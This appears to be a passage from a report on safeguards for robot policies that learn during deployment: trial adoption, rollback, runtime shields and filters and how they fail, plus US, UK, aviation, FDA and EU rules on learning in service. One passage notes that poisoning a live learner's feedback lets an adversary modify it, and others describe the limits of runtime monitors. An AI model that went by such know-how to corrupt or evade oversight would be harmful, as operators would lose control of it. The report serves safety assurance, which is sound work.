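The candidate can also take control for a limited trial. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), a new robot policy runs for a fixed number of attempts, with the old one as a fallback. The system adopts the new policy only if it passes every test, including a check that it has not lost skills gained in earlier updates. The system discards the new policy if it gets too little use to judge. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) applies a similar rule to software that defends computer networks,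 keeping the old version unless the new one passes a safety check and performs at least as well.

Short trials often lead to the wrong decision about a candidate policy. Suppose the current policy searches 90% of rooms successfully, and a candidate must succeed in at least 18 of 20 rooms to pass. A candidate that succeeds in only 80% of rooms will pass about one time in five, and one that is as good as the current policy will fail about one time in three. At five minutes per room, the trial takes 100 minutes.

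Risk also accumulates over repeated updates, and each update changes the risk of later ones. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) therefore treats the timing of all updates as a single problem with a limit on overall risk.

If a fault gets through, the robot can return to a saved version of its policy. This is quick if the robot carries a copy, but restoring the parameters may not be enough. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators*, the system's memory records a candidate policy's failures as advice against using the robot policy. After the system rejects the candidate, that advice could also stop it from using the old policy, which never made those mistakes. The system therefore relabels such advice whenever it adopts or rejects a policy.

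| Safeguard | Time needed | Use in a six-hour search |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter by Pan and colleagues | 0.01 seconds per command | Throughout |
| Shield by Carr and colleagues | 2 to 167 seconds to compute, for 37 to 5,976 states | Computed beforehand, and again if the map changes |
| Trial in 20 rooms | 100 minutes in the example | Three trials at most |
| Shadow mode | Six hours to rule out more than three harmful actions per search | One test, with no time left to use the result |
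| Return to a saved policy | Probably seconds | At any time, once somebody has noticed the fault |

Fast checks compare each action with a model, while slow checks measure how well the new policy performs. A robot that updates itself every few minutes can use only the fast checks.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they can fail when their models or sensors are wrong. If wet tiles reduce the search robot's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.35 metres to stop instead of 0.6. A monitor that still intervenes 0.6 metres before the edge lets the robot drive over it, even though all the software works as designed.

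Carr and colleagues' shield needs no probabilities, only a list of what can happen. If the aim is just to avoid certain states, the list may include events that never occur, but it must not omit any that do. This leaves the designer with a bad choice on a damaged floor, because leaving slab collapses off the list voids the guarantee, while listing a collapse as possible for every slab makes the shield block them all.

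The machine could instead learn the model. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, describe shields that software builds from observed behaviour, including a method that recomputes the shield at regular intervals. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, train a filter to learn which actions to block without a model of the machine's motion. They tested it on a soft robotic limb, whose movements are hard to describe in equations. Both approaches learn from experience, so they suit dangers that the machine can meet many times, such as wind, better than dangers that it can't, such as a collapsing slab.

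To guard against sensor errors, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different algorithms or types of sensor, because identical backup systems can fail together. A robot could check its camera against a probe that touches the floor. This would help in smoke but would not reveal hidden cracks.

A safeguard's measured accuracy can also become outdated as the robot learns. Suppose a stair detector is wrong 1% of the time in lit corridors and 20% of the time near dark stairwells. If the robot spends 5% of its time near stairwells during testing, the detector's overall error rate is about 2%. If the robot then learns to search near stairwells and spends half its time there, the rate rises to 10.5%, although the detector has not changed. Scarbro and Mangal avoid this problem by estimating the error rates separately for each true state. But smoke also changes those rates, and their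 intervals don't account for that, only for the limited number of test images.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) addresses another objection, that safeguards make machines too timid to be useful. It proves that a learner behind a suitable filter can still find the best of all safe policies. Consistent with this result, the shielded agents in Carr and colleagues' fuel task reached the best policy when they had enough time. The theorem does not help when the filter's sensors cannot tell a corridor from a stairwell and it blocks safe actions as a result.

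Most safeguards also check only for physical dangers, so a search robot could obey its shield and still run out of battery before finishing its search. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier monitors mainly prevent collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, and proposes also checking whether a command would leave a vehicle with enough resources to complete its mission.

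## What military, aviation, medical and EU rules say about learning in operation

Before a learning machine is deployed, someone has to decide whether its safeguards and test results are good enough. Engineers call the evidence behind that decision *assurance*. A test result describes the version tested, but live learning keeps replacing that version with untested ones. Most rules date from a time when machines changed only when an engineer changed them, and regulators have dealt with this problem in different ways.

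### What an approval can cover

To be 95% confident that the search robot makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one room in 1,000, engineers need to see it search about 3,000 rooms in a row without one, which takes 250 hours at five minutes per room. If the robot then updates its policy every 10 minutes during a six-hour search, it will use 36 versions, and the test covers only the first. Testing each later version as thoroughly would take another 250 hours, though each is used for only 10 minutes.

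The simplest solution is to approve a system whose policy stays frozen in operation. Any new version must be tested again before use, so engineers can update the policy between missions only if they have the resources for the tests.

An authority can also approve a range of changes in advance. Engineers might let the robot adjust its top speed on wet floors between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second, and test speeds across that range before the mission. This approach suits a few numbers with clear limits, such as a planner's settings, but not a whole neural network.

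The most ambitious option is to approve the learning process itself. Engineers test complete missions during which the robot learns, and count every harmful outcome, including those caused by a bad update. About 300 simulated missions without harm would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1% per mission. A fixed system would need just as many missions to support the same claim. The result holds only if the simulated buildings, operators and feedback resemble the real ones. It would not hold if an attacker corrupted the feedback in a way the engineers had not simulated.

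### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a search robot even if soldiers operated it. Several of its clauses cover changes to a system, but none covers live learning.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A modified version needs both approvals again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures go beyond what the earlier review covered. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including human-supervised ones that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks, but still requires them to be tested.

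After the first operational tests, any further change must be tested to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers also have to look for new *operating states*. If a system that could only search and track gains a third mode, that mode needs its own tests, and a change in how the system moves between modes may require new tests of the whole system. The check for new modes could miss the effects of live learning, because a network can behave quite differently in its old modes without gaining a new one. But the requirement to test any change would still apply, which makes untested live learning in a weapon very hard to reconcile with the directive.

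The rule on senior approval is less clear. A learning weapon's policy changes while its learning algorithm stays the same, so its developer could claim that the "system algorithms" had not changed. Small updates also add up. If each update changes the weapon's choice in 1% of situations, and the changes are independent and none reverses an earlier one, 50 updates will change its choice in about 39% of situations. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one would never see a substantial difference, so reviewers have to compare each version with the one that the officials approved.

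The directive also addresses the risk that a fixed weapon can become dangerous. Before use, its developers must show that they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and somebody must monitor changes in its surroundings, input data and the way people use it. The directive therefore relies on fast, tested updates to deal with changing conditions. The deputy head of the department can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, but this waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements.

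### What is in force, and whether people follow it

The directive's January 2023 text is the latest with a clear public record, but a replacement may have changed the clauses described here. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed that text as the most recent version in March 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, written after UN talks in early September, describes only the 2023 version.

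The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier that sends new parameters to a drone overnight would need this approval. The experiments on reward poisoning showed that an enemy who can influence a live learner's feedback can also modify the learner. A strict reading of the memorandum would therefore rule out live learning from any signal that an enemy can reach, which would include many battlefield signals because of jamming and decoys.

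A September 2026 rule on AI-assisted programming requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers AI tools that write software. It would not obviously cover a robot that changes its own parameters, although this could affect the robot's behaviour just as much.

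Other recent orders are meant to reduce delay. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September on equipment for stopping hostile drones. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a "material change" creates new risk, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected copy on 10 November, so some details may have changed. Delay is a risk when drones are attacking, but somebody has to measure a learning system's behaviour regularly to know whether a material change has occurred, and a rule against repeated reviews gives nobody a reason to do so.

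The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each from a different Pentagon project that uses AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects and some of the ten were at an early stage, so we can't tell from the survey how common the problem is. The office that helps teach staff the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

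### British rules and the Red Cross

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), on dependable AI in defence, covers unarmed systems too, so it would apply to a search robot that British forces used. It implements the ethical principles of an earlier policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). The reliability principle calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly as systems learn and evolve or move into new contexts.

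The British principle treats a changed machine and a changed environment as equally good reasons to test again. It doesn't forbid live learning, but it also doesn't specify how soon after an update the testing must happen. For a robot that changes every 10 minutes, a yearly review and a check before each update would both count as regular testing, though they offer very different protection.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A drone that adjusts only its estimate of the wind could meet this standard, but a weapon that changes its criteria for identifying targets during an attack almost certainly could not, because its commander would have to predict what it would learn. A weapon with a frozen policy could also fail, since its network may react unpredictably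 to a scene unlike its training data.

No treaty bans unpredictable autonomous weapons. In September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that autonomous weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" from a UN draft, according to Fakti, citing the Washington Post. In November, the states party to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and again called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

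### Aviation approves frozen models

European and US guidance sets a target of no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours for each type of failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure. Certification therefore depends largely on analysis of the design and on records of how engineers developed and checked it. Those records describe a particular version of the product, so they lose much of their value if the product changes by learning in flight.

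The second issue of the EU Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers models that learn before approval and stay frozen afterwards, but not models that continue to learn in operation. It also leaves reinforcement learning for later work, even when all the training takes place on the ground. Developers of the models it covers must define the conditions in which the model may operate and collect data in service to check that it remains safe. A manufacturer can retrain a model on those data, but must then get the new version approved as a change to the aircraft.

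European and US industry bodies have been working on a joint standard (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the US) and have likewise limited its first edition to models that do not learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI for the same reason.

Leaving live learning out of scope means that aviation has no agreed method for approving it yet, not that anyone has found it unsafe. NASA's F-15 tests show why such a method would be hard to design, since the engineers' stability margins held only when the neural network's weights were fixed. Neural-Fly, a drone controller that adapts to wind, is more promising because its stability proof covers the coefficients as they change.

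### Medical devices with approved plans for change

US medical law has gone furthest towards approving changes in advance. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. They can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, but any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs one.

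According to the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, first issued in final form in December 2024, a plan should contain:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with pass marks set in advance;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

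A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates the idea with imaginary software that watches the heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level of patients in intensive care and warns staff when someone becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If a retrained version achieves this under the agreed protocol, the manufacturer can release it. If the manufacturer then finds that the software could also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the FDA would have to review this new claim, because it is outside the plan and doctors might act on it differently.

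In 2020 the FDA authorised software that guides people through heart ultrasound scans, and the authorisation included such a plan.

A weak protocol could still let bad updates through. Suppose a retrained version that is no better than its predecessor has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions on independent sets of patients, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark with each one.

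The guidance covers both automatic and manual software changes, so in principle a plan could include live learning. But each new version must pass the agreed tests, and testing a warning system requires data from patients whose true condition is known. A search robot has no equivalent data for the building it is searching. It could test a new policy on stored records from earlier searches, which would catch some lost skills but would not show whether what it learned about the current building is correct.

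### The EU AI Act

Unlike most of these rules, the EU AI Act of 2024 refers directly to systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Its relevant duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and in listed uses such as recruitment and dispatching emergency services.

Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose dispatch software underestimates the danger in one district and sends fewer crews there. The crews then report fewer serious incidents, and if the software learns from their reports, it will rank the district even lower. The search robot that stopped using the stairs after two false failures was in a similar loop.

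Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new *conformity assessment*, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. But if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This resembles the FDA's plans, though the Act doesn't prescribe in the same detail what the provider must test before each change. A provider could try to describe the permitted changes so broadly, for example as "improved navigation", that almost anything would fit. How much protection the article gives will depend on whether assessors accept such descriptions.

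These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion would not cover a search robot that both soldiers and firefighters use, but the robot would have to meet these duties only if it also counts as high-risk.

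The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 may matter more for a fire brigade's robot. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027 and sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space. This limit is easy to check, but it does not protect against hazards inside that space, such as a rotten floor.

### The dispute over freezing

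The argument for freezing a policy is that people can rely on a machine only if the evidence about it still applies. Operators learn where a machine fails, investigators need to know which version was running, and engineers can reproduce a fault in a frozen policy. A frozen policy can still replan as its belief changes, while engineers prepare a better version for the next mission. The aviation agency's present guidance is consistent with this view, as is the Red Cross's demand that weapons have predictable effects. Supporters of live learning would have to show both organizations that a machine stays within known limits whatever it learns, for instance with a mathematical proof or tests of complete learning runs.

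A test result describes a policy in certain conditions, so it can become outdated when the policy or the conditions change. For example, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that in April 2020 a hospital in Michigan had to switch off a widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, and the program was raising false alarms.

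In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that medical regulators should prioritize continuous risk monitoring over planning for particular changes. They want evidence that a system remains reliable on new data and treats similar patients alike. *Position*, the 2026 paper against ignoring reward after deployment, also favors learning in operation, but its argument concerns lost performance, so it supports such learning on safety grounds only if the reward also measures safety.

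The Michigan case is strong evidence for monitoring but weaker evidence for live learning, because the hospital could switch the program off, work without it, and had time to test a replacement. A drone hit by an unexpected gust has to respond within a fraction of a second, and it would fall if switched off. The search robot lies between the two, since it can often stop and wait, though not beside a spreading fire.

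Which side is right for a given machine also depends on how often conditions change and how often updates go wrong. Suppose a robot with a frozen policy causes harm in 1% of missions under the conditions it was tested for and in 10% under changed conditions. A good update reduces the risk under changed conditions to 2% and leaves the risk under tested conditions at 1%. One mission in 20 produces a bad update, which raises the risk to 50% under both sets of conditions. The last row adds a check that catches 80% of bad updates and restores the original policy before any harm occurs.

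| Robot | Risk in tested conditions | Risk in changed conditions | Safer than freezing if conditions change in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1% | 10% | – |
| Learns without a check | 3.5% | 4.4% | More than 30% of missions |
| Learns with a check | 1.5% | 2.8% | More than 6% of missions |

The numbers are invented, but the two sides could settle their disagreement by measuring the real rates. Those who favour freezing worry about how often updates are bad, while those who favour learning worry about how often conditions change. An operator can estimate how often conditions change by monitoring a frozen fleet. Estimating how often updates are bad requires trials in which some robots learn and others stay frozen in the same changed conditions, with people counting the harm in both groups.
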